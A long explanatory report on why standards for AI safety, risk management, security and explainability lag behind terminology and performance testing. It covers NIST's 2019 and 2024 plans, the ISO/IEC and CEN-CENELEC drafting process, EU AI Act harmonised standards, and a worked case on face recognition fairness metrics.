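# Why standards for AI safety, risk management and trustworthiness lag behind, and what research they need

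## What AI standards are and which ones NIST called formative

Standards for artificial intelligence (AI) are published documents that define shared terms for AI systems, set out how to test them, or specify how an organisation should develop and manage them. In 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, published *U.S. Leadership in AI*, a plan for federal agencies. NIST found that some subjects, including terminology and performance testing, were ready for standards to be written. Standards on safety, risk management, explainability and security lagged behind. NIST described these as "in their formative stages" and thought they would especially benefit from research. The gap has partly closed since then, and people who work on standards disagree about why it has not closed completely.

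### Who writes standards, and how

NIST took its definition of a standard from Guide 2, a vocabulary shared by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Under that definition, a standard is a document that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use, and it must rest on consensus and have a recognised body's approval. An AI company's own safety policy and a research paper that proposes a new test do not meet this definition, however good they are, because no recognised body approved them.

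The main international body writing AI standards is SC 42, a committee that ISO and IEC set up jointly in October 2017. The engineering association IEEE and the American body ASTM International also publish AI standards, and the European bodies CEN and CENELEC run a joint committee, JTC 21. In the United States, private companies lead most of this work, and federal agencies take part as one interest among several. ISO's members are national standards bodies, one for each country. The experts they send come mostly from industry, government, universities, consumer groups, trade unions and testing firms.

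An ISO or IEC project starts with a small group of experts writing a working draft. The draft then goes to the whole committee for comment, and after that to every national body for a vote called the enquiry. Under the 2026 edition of the ISO/IEC directives, a draft passes the enquiry if two-thirds of the votes from the committee's participating members favour it and no more than a quarter of all votes oppose it. Abstentions do not count. Before the vote, the committee's chair must judge that there is consensus, meaning general agreement without "sustained opposition" on a substantial issue from an important part of the interests concerned. An objector has a right to be heard but cannot veto the draft, because consensus does not require unanimity.

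According to ISO's public guide *Consumers and Standards*, developing a standard takes about three years on average. If experts cannot settle the technical issues in time, the committee may publish a Technical Specification, a document used until members agree on a full standard.

Nobody has to follow a standard until a law or a contract refers to it. A standard that JTC 21 writes at the European Commission's request to support the EU's AI Act becomes a harmonised standard once the Commission cites it in the Official Journal. Anyone who follows it then gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities presume that the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A badly founded harmonised standard would therefore mislead engineers and also give legal cover to those who followed it.

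### Four kinds of standard

Standards serve quite different purposes. A terminology standard defines terms. The basic one for AI is ISO/IEC 22989, which SC 42 completed in 2022. A performance-testing standard specifies how to measure and report how well a system does its task, but doesn't set a minimum level of performance.

An outcome standard sets a measurable result that a product must reach and leaves the means open. One for bicycle helmets, for example, caps the shock that reaches a dummy head in a drop test but lets the maker choose the foam. NIST calls this a "performance-based" standard, a term that is easy to confuse with performance testing. A process standard prescribes steps that an organisation must follow but doesn't fix the result, so a firm could comply fully and still release a system that fails. One example is ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard on how an organisation manages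 its AI work.

Three of the four types build on one another. An outcome standard needs an agreed test, and an agreed test needs agreed terms. NIST's *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024) says that testing standards would supply the metrics for outcome standards, which would in turn let people define what counts as an effective safeguard. Process standards don't depend on the others in this way. A committee can write one before anyone has agreed how to measure the property it covers, so NIST called process-oriented frameworks "especially important" while the metrics are missing.

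Conformity assessment is checking whether a product or an organisation meets a standard. The maker may do it alone, or an outside body may do it and issue a certificate. The kind of standard determines what the check can establish. For an outcome standard, the assessor runs the test and compares a number with a limit, while for a process standard, the assessor looks for evidence that people carried out the steps. Either check can lead to a certificate, and a buyer who sees only the certificate may not know which one was done.

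### The 2019 plan

The plan grew out of Executive Order 13859, which President Donald Trump signed on 11 February 2019 to maintain American leadership in AI. The order required the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST, to produce a plan for federal work on technical standards for "reliable, robust, and trustworthy" AI systems. NIST asked for public comments, held a workshop and delivered the plan on 9 August.

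NIST divided the field into nine areas. Six were vocabulary, data and knowledge, the way people interact with AI systems, metrics, networking, and methods for testing performance and reporting the results. The other three were safety, risk management and trustworthiness. Trustworthiness covers accuracy, explainability, resiliency, safety, reliability, objectivity and security. NIST acknowledged that the areas overlap, and safety is both its own area and a part of trustworthiness. Trustworthiness is also an odd mixture, since engineers measure accuracy every day but have no accepted measure of explainability.

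NIST recorded whether each area had standards available and whether more were in development. Eight of the nine areas had both. Only trustworthiness had no approved standard available.

Safety and risk management both had a mark under "available", which seems to conflict with the sentence about formative stages, but the footnotes explain most of the discrepancy. "Available" meant only that some standards body had approved some relevant standard, and NIST's example for risk management was ISO/IEC 27005, a 2018 standard on information-security risk in general. SC 42 had published just three documents by then, all about big data. Its AI vocabulary was a working draft, and its guidance on AI risk management was a new proposal. The table counted standards borrowed from older technologies, which made the field look more mature than it was.

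NIST's judgement of readiness, on the page after the table, is a better guide than the table itself. The agency considered terminology, data, human interaction, metrics, networking, performance testing and industry-specific standards more "primed" for standards development than safety, risk management and "some aspects of trustworthiness such as explainability or security". It was even more doubtful about societal and ethical concerns. People broadly agreed that these belonged in AI standards, but NIST found it unclear how to include them or whether there was enough science to support doing so.

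NIST's reason for not simply writing the missing standards and correcting them later was that standards can fail by coming too early or too late. If a committee starts before enough people understand the technology well, the standard may not suit its purpose and may hold back better methods. If it finishes too late, companies have already built their infrastructure around their own methods, and the incumbents have the market power to keep a standard from gaining acceptance.

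NIST repeated the warning in stronger terms in 2024, writing that a premature standard could prove "ill-founded or even counterproductive". Companies would probably ignore such a standard if it were voluntary, and if a government made it compulsory, it could slow innovation for little benefit. As a middle option, NIST pointed to guidelines and technical reports, which committees can produce faster but with less consensus.

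AI standards are especially likely to arrive late because AI products can work without them. Telephones from different makers cannot connect until the makers agree on a protocol, so that standard has to exist before the market does, but an image classifier or a chatbot needs no such agreement. NIST observed that AI standards have therefore tended to serve a "trailing edge" function, arriving when products are already gaining ground. As a result, a safety standard can be too late for the market and still too early for the science, because millions of people may already use a kind of system before researchers know how to measure whether it is safe.

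### What changed in 2024

President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI called for a new plan, this one for working with other countries on standards, and NIST published it in July 2024. The agency judged topics by four criteria: whether experts and others had identified a clear need, whether international involvement would improve the result, whether speed mattered, and whether the scientific groundwork existed or could be built up. It sorted the topics into three tiers: those "urgently needed and ready for standardization", those that needed more scientific work or maturity, and those that needed significant foundational work.

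Two of the four subjects from the 2019 sentence rose to the top tier. The comparison looks like this:

| Subject | 2019 | 2024 | What still needed research in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminology | Ready | Ready | No research gap named, but newer terms such as fine-tuning and red-teaming still needed agreement |
| Performance testing | Ready | Ready | Protocols for red-teaming; tests of effects on people in realistic settings |
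| Risk management | Formative | Ready | How an organisation should set and apply its tolerance for risk |
| Security | Formative | Ready | How to measure whether safeguards work and hold up |
| Safety | Formative | No entry of its own | Which tests work best for risks to safety |
| Explainability | Formative | Needs foundational work | Which techniques are useful, and for what purposes |

Red-teaming, which appears twice in the table, means deliberately attacking a system to find its failures. NIST listed it under measurement, along with the question of whether safeguards hold up, but both bear directly on security.

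NIST's promotion of risk management is less of an advance than it seems, because the three documents it was based on are all about process. These are NIST's own AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, the guidance in ISO/IEC 23894 and the management standard ISO/IEC 42001. They help an organisation think about risk in an orderly way, but NIST still wanted foundational work on how an organisation should decide how much risk to tolerate. Security had a firmer technical base, including research on attacks specific to machine learning, such as those that corrupt a model's training data or extract private information from it. But a committee that wanted to specify which defences suffice would still need the measurements that NIST had held back for further study.

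Safety was one of the nine areas in 2019, but it is not a heading in the 2024 ranking, where it comes up mainly as an example of a risk for which nobody had yet settled which tests are most effective. The omission probably reflects NIST's decision to divide the subject by type of activity rather than by property, and is weak evidence of its priorities. As a result, the ranking doesn't show whether a standard for AI safety as such was ready. The parts that were ready were vocabulary, procedure and some general testing methods.

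NIST kept explainability in the bottom tier because it saw a significant gap in the evidence on what explainability techniques are good for, although researchers had proposed many ways to show how a system reaches its decisions. It also suggested that people discussing explainability standards should ask whether testing and transparency might bring similar benefits. NIST put conformity assessment in the middle tier because an assessor has nothing to check until somebody has written the standard.

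NIST applied its criteria by judgement, without a scoring method, and noted that the field still needed a rigorous way to decide when a topic is ready, so the ranking is best read as informed opinion. It remained in place after a change of president. Dunietz, Latonero and Roberts (2025) made only minor editorial updates when they prepared the April 2025 edition of the plan. In a January 2026 report for NIST, *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, the outside economist Lane (2026) still described AI standards development as being in its early stages. Lane added that there is no shared method for finding out whether a standard, once written, increases trust or innovation, a problem that applies to every subject in the table.

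In both plans, NIST preferred outcome standards to prescriptive ones because outcome standards leave engineers free to find their own solutions. But the committees had little to base such standards on. By June 2024, SC 42 had published 28 projects and had another 33 in progress. NIST counted three of the published projects and four of those in progress as focused on measurement.

### Why performance testing came first

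A worked example shows what a subject looks like when it is ready. Suppose a model examines 1,000 X-ray images for fractures. Specialists have already established that 100 of the images contain a fracture and 900 do not. Comparing the model's verdicts with theirs gives four counts, which together make up a confusion matrix:

| | Model reports a fracture | Model reports none |
|---|---|---|
| Fracture present | 90 true positives | 10 false negatives |
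| No fracture | 30 false positives | 870 true negatives |

Anyone can now calculate the usual measures. Precision, the share of the model's alarms that are correct, is 90 / (90 + 30) = 75%. Recall, the share of real fractures that the model finds, is 90 / (90 + 10) = 90%. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is (90 + 870) / 1,000 = 96%.

The three numbers describe the same model but give different impressions of it. Accuracy makes the model look best but is the least informative, because healthy images outnumber fractures nine to one. A model that never reported a fracture would score 90% on accuracy and zero on recall.

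ISO/IEC's *Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (Technical Specification 4213, 2022) turns this practice into common rules. It takes its basic vocabulary from ISO/IEC 22989, so that terminology standard had to come first. The specification gives the formulas and warns against relying on accuracy alone when one class dominates the data. It then sets out five steps: determine the task, specify the metrics, conduct the evaluation, collect and analyse the data, and generate the results. Much of the document covers how a correct calculation can still mislead, for instance when test images leak into the training data, when the sample does not represent real use, or when the model is compared only with a weak one. Two laboratories that follow the specification should be able to compare their figures.

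SC 42 could write this Technical Specification because it was codifying measures that researchers had long used. NIST had run the Text Retrieval Conference, a shared test for search systems, since 1992. More than 250 groups had taken part by 2019, and the conference had helped to establish precision and recall as the field's common measures. Even so, the work was slow. The Technical Specification appeared three years after NIST had called the subject ready, and the full standard to replace it, ISO/IEC's *Performance measurement for AI classification, regression, clustering and recommendation tasks* (2026), was still a draft when it entered the enquiry stage in May 2026.

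TS 4213 does not specify whether 90% recall is acceptable, and it hardly could, because the answer depends on how the system is used. Missing ten fractures in a hundred might be tolerable if a radiologist reads every image afterwards, but not if the patient is sent home based on the model's output alone. Almost nobody would mind the same recall in a spam filter. A performance-testing standard can leave the decision about what is acceptable to whoever uses the system and still be useful, because the number means the same thing to everyone who reads it.

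One could try to calculate "safe" the same way, by filling in the same four cells. Suppose a chatbot receives 100 dangerous requests and 900 harmless ones, and refuses 90 of the dangerous ones and 30 of the harmless ones. The results are again 75% and 90%, and TS 4213 would serve well enough for the calculation.

But the figures now describe how the chatbot sorts a particular list of requests, which falls well short of showing that it is safe. A fracture on an X-ray is either there or not, and specialists can usually settle which, but whether a request is dangerous may depend on who is asking and what they do with the answer. The X-rays can also be a fair sample of the patients a hospital will see, whereas a person who wants to misuse a chatbot will look for wording that isn't on the list. And a confusion matrix gives every error in a cell the same weight, even though one of the ten dangerous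 answers might do more harm than the other nine together. Before a committee could standardise the calculation, somebody would have to specify which event to count, who decides that it has happened, and which situations the sample has to cover.

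## How far each kind of AI standard has got

By December 2026, standards bodies had published or drafted at least one document on every subject that NIST called formative in 2019. The table lists the main ones, with the latest stage on record for each. European documents carry the prefix "prEN" as drafts and "EN" once CEN and CENELEC publish them. Requirements are provisions that a firm must meet to claim that it follows a document. Guidance is advice, and a technical report (TR) contains only information. Judging by their scopes, none of these documents sets a numeric threshold that a system must reach to count as safe, secure or fair enough.

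| Area | Document | Latest stage on record | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminology | ISO/IEC 22989 | Published 2022; amendment on generative AI in progress, March 2026 | Definitions |
| Performance testing | ISO/IEC TS 4213 (classification) | Published 2022; replacement in enquiry, May 2026 | Test method |
| Performance testing | ISO/IEC 23282 (language processing) | Draft approved with comments, February 2026 | Test method, with requirements |
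| Management systems | ISO/IEC 42001 | Published 2023 | Requirements |
| Management systems | EN 18286 | Published July 2026; cited in EU law, October 2026 | Requirements |
| Risk management | ISO/IEC 23894 | Published 2023 | Guidance |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Enquiry; German comment period ended November 2026 | Requirements |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Enquiry, May 2026 | Requirements |
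| Accuracy and robustness | ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Draft; ballot due to end April 2026 | Test method |
| Accuracy and robustness | prEN 18229-2 | Draft, about to go to the Commission, February 2026 | Requirements and guidance |
| Security | ISO/IEC 27090 | In progress, March 2026 | Guidance |
| Security | prEN 18282 | Enquiry, May 2026 | Requirements |
| Explainability | ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Published 2025 | Guidance |
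| Functional safety | ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published 2024 | Technical report |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | Draft, due at the Commission by June 2026 | Requirements |
| Data quality | prEN 18284 | Draft, due at the Commission by June 2026 | Requirements and guidance |

Committees move drafts along every few weeks, so the entries from early 2026 may already be out of date.

### International standards

The subjects that were ready in 2019 are still ahead, and SC 42 is extending them to newer systems. NIST's March 2026 slides, *The International AI Standards Landscape*, list the projects its staff contribute to. These include an amendment to ISO/IEC 22989 on generative AI (systems that produce text or images) and ISO/IEC 42119, a series on testing AI systems that has two parts on red-teaming. The two parts on red-teaming are progress, since in 2024 NIST still listed red-teaming protocols among the matters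 that needed research.

Language systems are getting their own test standards. The February issue of the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) describes ISO/IEC 23282 as a guide to choosing, applying and interpreting measures of how well a system processes language. SC 42 had also just approved a more ambitious project, ISO/IEC 26200, on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. It is meant to cover testing methods, performance criteria, bias, risk management and security in one document. If it takes three years, the ISO average, it would appear in early 2029.

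SC 42 is working on part 3 of ISO/IEC 24029, which gives a statistical method for assessing the robustness of neural networks. Like TS 4213, it does not set a minimum acceptable result. NIST's list also includes a project on assessing the reliability of AI systems and one on the risks of generative AI. A NIST employee edits a further project, a common data format for reporting AI incidents. Without comparable incident records, nobody can work out how often a given kind of failure occurs.

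International work on AI security comes mainly from SC 27, the ISO and IEC committee for information security. Its ISO/IEC 27090 is guidance on threats to AI systems, so firms cannot be certified against it.

Explainability standards have progressed least. ISO/IEC TS 6254 sets out the aims of explanation and the available approaches, but it is a Technical Specification, not yet a full standard. NIST's March slides still place explainability in the bottom tier, though that ranking is carried over from 2024.

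Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protective system working correctly, such as the sensor that stops a press when a hand is in the way. Engineers in this field are used to numerical limits. For example, IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, requires a continuously operating system at the strictest level to have less than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. ISO/IEC TR 5469 discusses how AI might fit into such systems, but as a technical report it cannot impose such a limit. SC 42 has since begun a Technical Specification, ISO/IEC 22440, meant to contain requirements.

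SC 42 has also started to prepare for certification. By February 2026 it had approved, with comments, a draft framework for designing schemes to assess AI systems. National bodies were also voting on a new project for assessing "functional correctness", which roughly means whether a system gives the right outputs. The committee had reason to choose this property, because performance tests already measure something close to it, so an assessor would have something to check.

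### European drafts

Europe has gone further than SC 42 in writing requirements, because the AI Act needs them. The Act's main rules apply to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement. JTC 21 is writing standards to give providers a way to comply with those rules.

So far only EN 18286, on quality management, has been both adopted and cited in the Official Journal. When the enquiry closed at the end of January 2026, the draft had failed both voting criteria, the number of countries in favour and the share of population they represent. ETUC reported that national bodies had submitted 1,288 comments. JTC 21 then revised the text quickly. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the standard's adoption to 12 July and its citation to 14 October.

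EN 18286 gained legal effect under the AI Act only when it was cited in October, and that effect covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) was therefore premature in July when it described EN 18286 as the first harmonised standard for the Act and said that it "changes everything". EN 18286 is a process standard that covers governance, documentation and control over a system's life. A provider that follows it still has to show by other means that its system is accurate, robust and secure.

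ETUC notes that nobody intends to harmonise ISO/IEC 42001 under the AI Act, so a firm that follows it gains no presumption of conformity. Firms that already hold a certificate for it could miss this, because JTC 21 has also proposed adopting the standard in Europe and its subject looks much the same.

The draft on risk management, prEN 18228, is the next most important because the definitions of harm and hazard in other drafts come from it. It went to national bodies for enquiry in May (CEN, *AI Risk Management*, 2026), and in Germany the public could comment from 11 September to 11 November (DIN, *AI Risk Management*, 2026). The scope in CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management* requires providers to establish "objective criteria for risk acceptability", so each provider has to decide for itself which risks are acceptable and be able to defend that decision.

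Two more drafts reached enquiry in the same month. The catalogue entry for CEN's prEN 18282, on cybersecurity, gives a submission date of 7 May, about eight months late. The logging draft, prEN 18229-1, followed on 28 May, more than fifteen months late.

The logging draft, for example, constrains providers without giving a figure. Logging means automatically recording what a system does. The text in CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* ties the duties to the kind of harm that could occur. If the harm would be irreversible, the provider must keep the logs until somebody can identify the harm and attribute it. That could be a week for a factory robot and many years for a system that rejects housing applicants. An assessor can check whether a provider has considered how long to keep logs and acted on it, though two assessors may well disagree about the right period.

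The standard for accuracy and robustness is harder to trace. In February, the trustworthiness framework had two parts, with logging, transparency and human oversight in part 1 and accuracy and robustness in part 2. By May, part 1 covered only logging. Luxembourg's quality portal, Portail Qualité, now lists transparency as part 2 and human oversight as part 3, so the text on accuracy and robustness has probably moved to a different number. The scope in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), from Serbia's standards body, ISS, describes "high-level horizontal requirements" and a method for fitting them to particular uses. "Horizontal" means that the same document applies to every sector, so a committee could hardly set one error rate for both exam marking and power grids.

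JTC 21 is also drafting two standards on bias and data. prEN 18283 defines measures and requirements for bias that the provider did not intend, whether it comes from the data or from the design of the algorithm. prEN 18284 contains metrics for properties such as how representative and complete a dataset is. Both drafts had a three-day review in Delft in January and were due to go to the Commission by 15 June, before their enquiries. A separate technical report will explain how all these standards fit together. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, the report will contain neither requirements nor guidance, and following it will not give a presumption of conformity.

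CEN and CENELEC had meant to have the whole set ready by now. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced exceptional measures to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026, including a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed texts. At least the logging standard will miss that date, since the catalogue entry for its draft gives 30 May 2027 for publication. Even the later date assumes that the vote goes smoothly, which it did not for EN 18286.

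### Preparatory work in the United States

American agencies do not write harmonised standards, but NIST has tried to speed up the early part of the process. In March 2025 it started a pilot project on "zero drafts". NIST selects a topic, publishes an outline, collects comments from anyone, and uses them to write a full text. It then plans to give the text to a standards body, whose members can develop it further or decline it. The committee would have a detailed proposal to start from, and people who could not afford to sit on the committee would have had a say in it.

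NIST offered four topics and took up two: the testing and evaluation of AI systems, and the documentation of models and datasets. NIST (2025) published its outline on testing that summer and asked for comments by 12 September. The outline describes the planned document as an overarching framework that would help practitioners design suitable tests for a particular system and would complement the ISO/IEC testing standards.

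In March 2026, a year after the launch, NIST staff were still turning the outlines into text. The pilot may still turn out to be faster than the usual route, but with no finished draft after a year, there is little evidence of that so far. Both topics also come from the top tier of NIST's ranking, where the science was already good enough. A zero draft saves time when experts know what to write but haven't written it yet. It would help much less with explainability, where they lack the evidence.

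NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but the work that NIST's slides describe is mostly evaluation. CAISI tests American and foreign AI systems. Developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones) give it access before release under voluntary agreements so that it can look for national security risks. It also develops best practices for security and contributes to research on measuring AI systems. GovCIO Media's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up* (2026) describes a CAISI project to lower the barriers to using AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) in sectors such as healthcare. Stevie Bergman, who heads applied systems at CAISI, said that the organisations adopting these systems need to be able to evaluate and choose between them.

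Committees could base standards on evaluations like these, which are not standards themselves. A test is easier to codify once it has been used many times.

The widest recent survey of the field is an "environmental scan" that ASTM International carried out with NIST funding and announced on 12 March (ASTM International, 2026). The team drew on public databases of standards, strategy documents from government and industry, and the views of people in government, industry and universities. It wanted to find out where standards are mature, where new needs are emerging, and which subjects should come first in pre-standardisation research, meaning work on definitions, metrics and test methods that later standards can build on.

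Public summaries of the scan are much more specific about the gaps than about the mature areas. *ASCET Report Explores the Current Landscape of AI Standards* (2026), from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), describes NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the work of SC 42 as influential. It names three areas where standards are lacking, insufficient or fragmented: bias, the origin and history of data, and how people interact with AI and interpret its outputs. ANSI runs SC 42's secretariat and is a partner in the project behind the scan, so its praise for the committee should be given somewhat less weight. The list of gaps is more credible because it includes subjects SC 42 has been working on for years.

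Two of the scan's recommendations are research tasks. The first is to develop benchmarks (shared tests) for factuality and trustworthiness, and the second is to develop interpretability techniques (ways to understand how a model arrives at its outputs) that fit with standards. The other recommendations concern the standards process and the people in it, such as a more agile way of writing standards, priorities for each sector, and better training in evaluating and reducing risk. A scan like this is good at finding subjects that lack adequate documents, but it can't show whether existing documents make anyone safer. Lane found no shared method for answering that question.

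### Laws that rely on standards

The EU's AI Act gives standards more legal weight than any other AI law discussed here. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission checks the content of each finished standard against the Act before publishing its reference in the Official Journal. The check on EN 18286 took about three months from the standard's adoption.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July to postpone the deadline. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that the rules for certain high-risk systems now apply from December 2027, and those for high-risk systems built into regulated products from August 2028. The delay helps less than it appears to. If the logging standard comes out on 30 May 2027 and the Commission again needs three months, providers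 will have about three months to adapt before the December 2027 deadline.

The Commission began to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Providers of the most advanced models must deal with risks such as harmful manipulation and loss of human control, which are the dangers people most often have in mind when they speak of AI safety. None of the European documents in the table addresses those duties, because JTC 21 is writing for high-risk systems. In place of a standard, the Commission has endorsed a code of practice that companies can sign.

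American states use standards more loosely. California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework that explains how they take account of national and international standards, but following a particular standard does not give them a presumption of conformity. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks.

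Illinois will in practice need more from standards. From 2028, large frontier developers there must undergo independent audits every year, and an auditor needs criteria to judge them against. Auditors could use ISO/IEC 42001 to assess management, but no document in the table sets a level of safety for a frontier model. Unless a suitable standard appears in the next year or so, auditors will probably have to rely heavily on the developers' own frameworks.

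### Whether the gap has closed

Measured by the number of documents, the gap of 2019 has largely closed for risk management and is closing for security. A company that wants to manage AI risk can choose between guidance and certifiable requirements, and in Europe a dedicated standard is at a late stage of drafting. The documents on explainability and functional safety so far offer only information or advice.

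Some subjects now look less ready for standards than they did in 2019. That year, NIST counted data and human interaction among the subjects that were ready. Seven years later, the ASTM scan found serious gaps in both, and NIST now puts the design of human–AI interaction for decision-making in its bottom tier, next to explainability. Part of the change is that the newer categories are narrower. But these subjects probably also looked ready in 2019 because nobody had yet tried to write the difficult parts. Data formats were easy to agree on, but it is harder to decide what a user needs to see in order to notice that a system is wrong.

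In 2019, some subjects had standards and others had none. Now nearly every subject has standards, published or on the way, that tell a firm what to do or how to measure, but no subject has standards that set a limit. Even for performance testing, TS 4213 leaves the reader to decide what recall is acceptable.

That omission does little harm in performance testing, where the user can judge the figure. In risk management, the people who bear the risk have no such figure. The provider chooses the criterion and carries out the assessment, and if the Commission eventually cites prEN 18228, doing so properly will give the provider a legal presumption of conformity.

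JTC 21 may have been right to leave numbers out of its drafts. A horizontal standard is the wrong place for most limits, because a committee for medical devices or lifts would know far better what its own sector can tolerate. But that committee would still need a test that measures the right property and a reason to prefer one limit to another.

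## The view that measurement science must come first

People who put measurement science first say the limits are missing because researchers cannot yet measure most of the properties they would apply to. Until researchers can, a committee that set a limit would be choosing a number for which no scale exists.

### The argument

An outcome standard needs a metric, a rule for turning what a system does into a number. The metric needs a defined property to measure, or nobody can say what the number means. It also needs a repeatable test, so that two laboratories testing the same system get nearly the same number. Helmet makers have all of this because shock is a physical quantity with a unit.

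Safety, robustness and fairness have no units of measurement. In 2024, NIST repeated its warning about premature standards and added that such a standard could turn out to be "technically incoherent". This is a more serious fault than being too strict or too lenient. A committee can correct a lenient limit in the next edition, once accidents have exposed it. But if the committee never defined the property, two firms can satisfy the same clause with tests that contradict each other, and no result will show which of them is wrong.

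The argument leaves process standards untouched, because they don't depend on a measurement.

### The research NIST asked for, and who agrees

In the research agenda that came with the 2019 plan, NIST wanted federal agencies to develop metrics and data sets for assessing reliability, robustness and other parts of trustworthiness. It also wanted them to favour approaches that were easy to understand and obtain and that could lead to a standard. Those conditions exclude a good deal of respectable academic work, because a standards committee can do little with a test that only its inventor can run or that depends on private data.

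NIST also asked for research on risk-management strategies, including ways to monitor and reduce risks. It asked for benchmarks, challenge problems and testbeds, which are facilities where researchers can experiment on realistic systems with real operational data. NIST wanted people from different disciplines to study how standards could include ethical considerations. Part of this agenda was unfinished five years later, when NIST was still calling for faster research on how to measure whether safeguards work.

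NIST remains the clearest advocate of the view. The European think tank Centre for Future Generations shares the diagnosis and puts it more bluntly. In its *We have no science of safe AI*, Janků, Reddel, Yampolskiy and Hausenloy call safe AI "an unsolved scientific problem" and argue that rigorous safety metrics do not exist. However, they don't think standards should wait, and want governments to create them while funding the research. They also want standards to be proportional to a system's capabilities, which would require a reliable measure of capability. That is hard to reconcile with their own finding that capability evaluations have fundamental limitations.

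Governments also cooperate through an international network for advanced AI measurement. The network is only weak evidence that its members would put measurement before standards, since they can work on both in parallel.

### Face recognition as a test case

Face recognition is a useful test of the argument because researchers measured a disputed property, differences in error rates between demographic groups, before a committee standardised the measurement. A face recognition algorithm turns each photograph into a list of numbers and compares two lists to produce a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold the operator has chosen, the system declares a match. It can wrongly link photographs of two different people, which is a false match, or fail to link two photographs of the same person, which is a false non-match.

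NIST has tested commercial face recognition algorithms since 2000. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people, taken from American mugshots, immigration applications, visa applications and border crossings. False match rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100. False non-match rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. On the good-quality application photographs, false matches were most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and least common for Eastern Europeans, although several algorithms developed in China did well on East Asian faces. Women had two to five times as many false matches as men.

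Much of the work was defining what to measure. Critics of face recognition had often cited two studies of software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph, which is a different task from recognising someone. Academic studies of recognition itself usually held the false match rate constant across groups and compared false non-match rates, which in effect gives each group its own threshold. Real systems almost always use one threshold for everybody, so this method hid the differences in false match rates, which turned out to be larger than those in false non-match rates. Grother and colleagues therefore reported both error rates for every group at a fixed threshold.

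#### Two measures, two verdicts

With eight groups and two kinds of error, each algorithm has sixteen error rates, and a buyer or regulator comparing dozens of algorithms will want fewer. Researchers soon proposed two ways to combine them. Scientists at Idiap, a Swiss research institute, published the Fairness Discrepancy Rate (FDR) in November 2020, and NIST scientists published the Inequity Rate (IR) in March 2021. The first uses differences and the second uses ratios:

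FDR = 1 − [α × (highest − lowest false match rate) + (1 − α) × (highest − lowest false non-match rate)]

IR = (highest ÷ lowest false match rate)^α × (highest ÷ lowest false non-match rate)^(1 − α)

The weight α, between 0 and 1, expresses how much the user cares about false matches. A perfectly even algorithm scores 1 on either measure. A more uneven algorithm has a lower FDR, down towards 0, and a higher IR, which has no upper limit.

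A sample from NIST's data shows how far apart the two can be:

| Error | Lowest group | Highest group | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False match | 0.001% | 0.05% | 0.049 points | 50 |
| False non-match | 1.29% | 6.54% | 5.25 points | 5.1 |

With equal weights, the FDR is 1 − (0.5 × 0.00049 + 0.5 × 0.0525), or about 0.97, which looks nearly perfect, but the IR is the square root of 50 × 5.1, or about 16, which looks terrible. The FDR is high because false matches are rare in absolute terms, so the fiftyfold gap in false match rates between groups accounts for less than 1% of the amount the formula subtracts.

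If a committee had written in 2021 that a system must "perform equally across groups", this algorithm could have passed or failed depending on which formula the tester preferred. NIST warned about this kind of incoherence, and regulators faced the same choice. The European Commission proposed the AI Act that year. In *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms*, Howard, Laird and colleagues (2022) read the proposal as requiring audits of biometric systems for discriminatory impacts, although no international standard existed for measuring fairness in such systems.

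Howard and colleagues compared the two measures on real error rates for 126 algorithms. NIST had published both error rates for each group at a single threshold, but only as charts in an annex, so the team copied them out by hand. More than 95% of the FDR scores fell between 0.9 and 1, and α had to be at least 0.99 before false matches typically counted for half of the result. The IR handled the two kinds of error better, but it has no upper limit, which makes scores hard to interpret. It is also undefined if one group has no errors, because the formula then divides by zero.

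The team proposed a third measure based on the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It runs from 0 to 1 and still works if a group has no errors. It was the only one of the three measures to meet all the criteria for a good measure, but the team had written those criteria, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. The team also showed how to cheat on the measure. If three groups have 5, 5 and 10 errors, the coefficient is 0.25. Merging the first two groups makes the counts 10 and 10, so the coefficient falls to zero although the algorithm has not changed. A standard therefore has to require testers to state how they defined the groups.

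#### What the committee agreed

The ISO and IEC committee for biometrics, SC 37, began with vocabulary. In 2019 it was drafting a technical report on demographic effects, and NIST borrowed the term "demographic differential" from the draft. ISO (2021) published the report in June 2021. By then the committee had started work on the standard itself, ISO/IEC 19795-10.

| Date | Research | Standards work |
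|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | NIST publishes error rates by group | Technical report on terms under way |
| August 2020 | | Project for the standard opens |
| November 2020 | Idiap proposes the FDR | |
| March 2021 | NIST scientists propose the IR | |
| May 2021 | | First working draft |
| March 2022 | Howard and colleagues compare the measures | |
| July 2022 | NIST reports on summary measures | |
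| August 2022 | | Fourth working draft |
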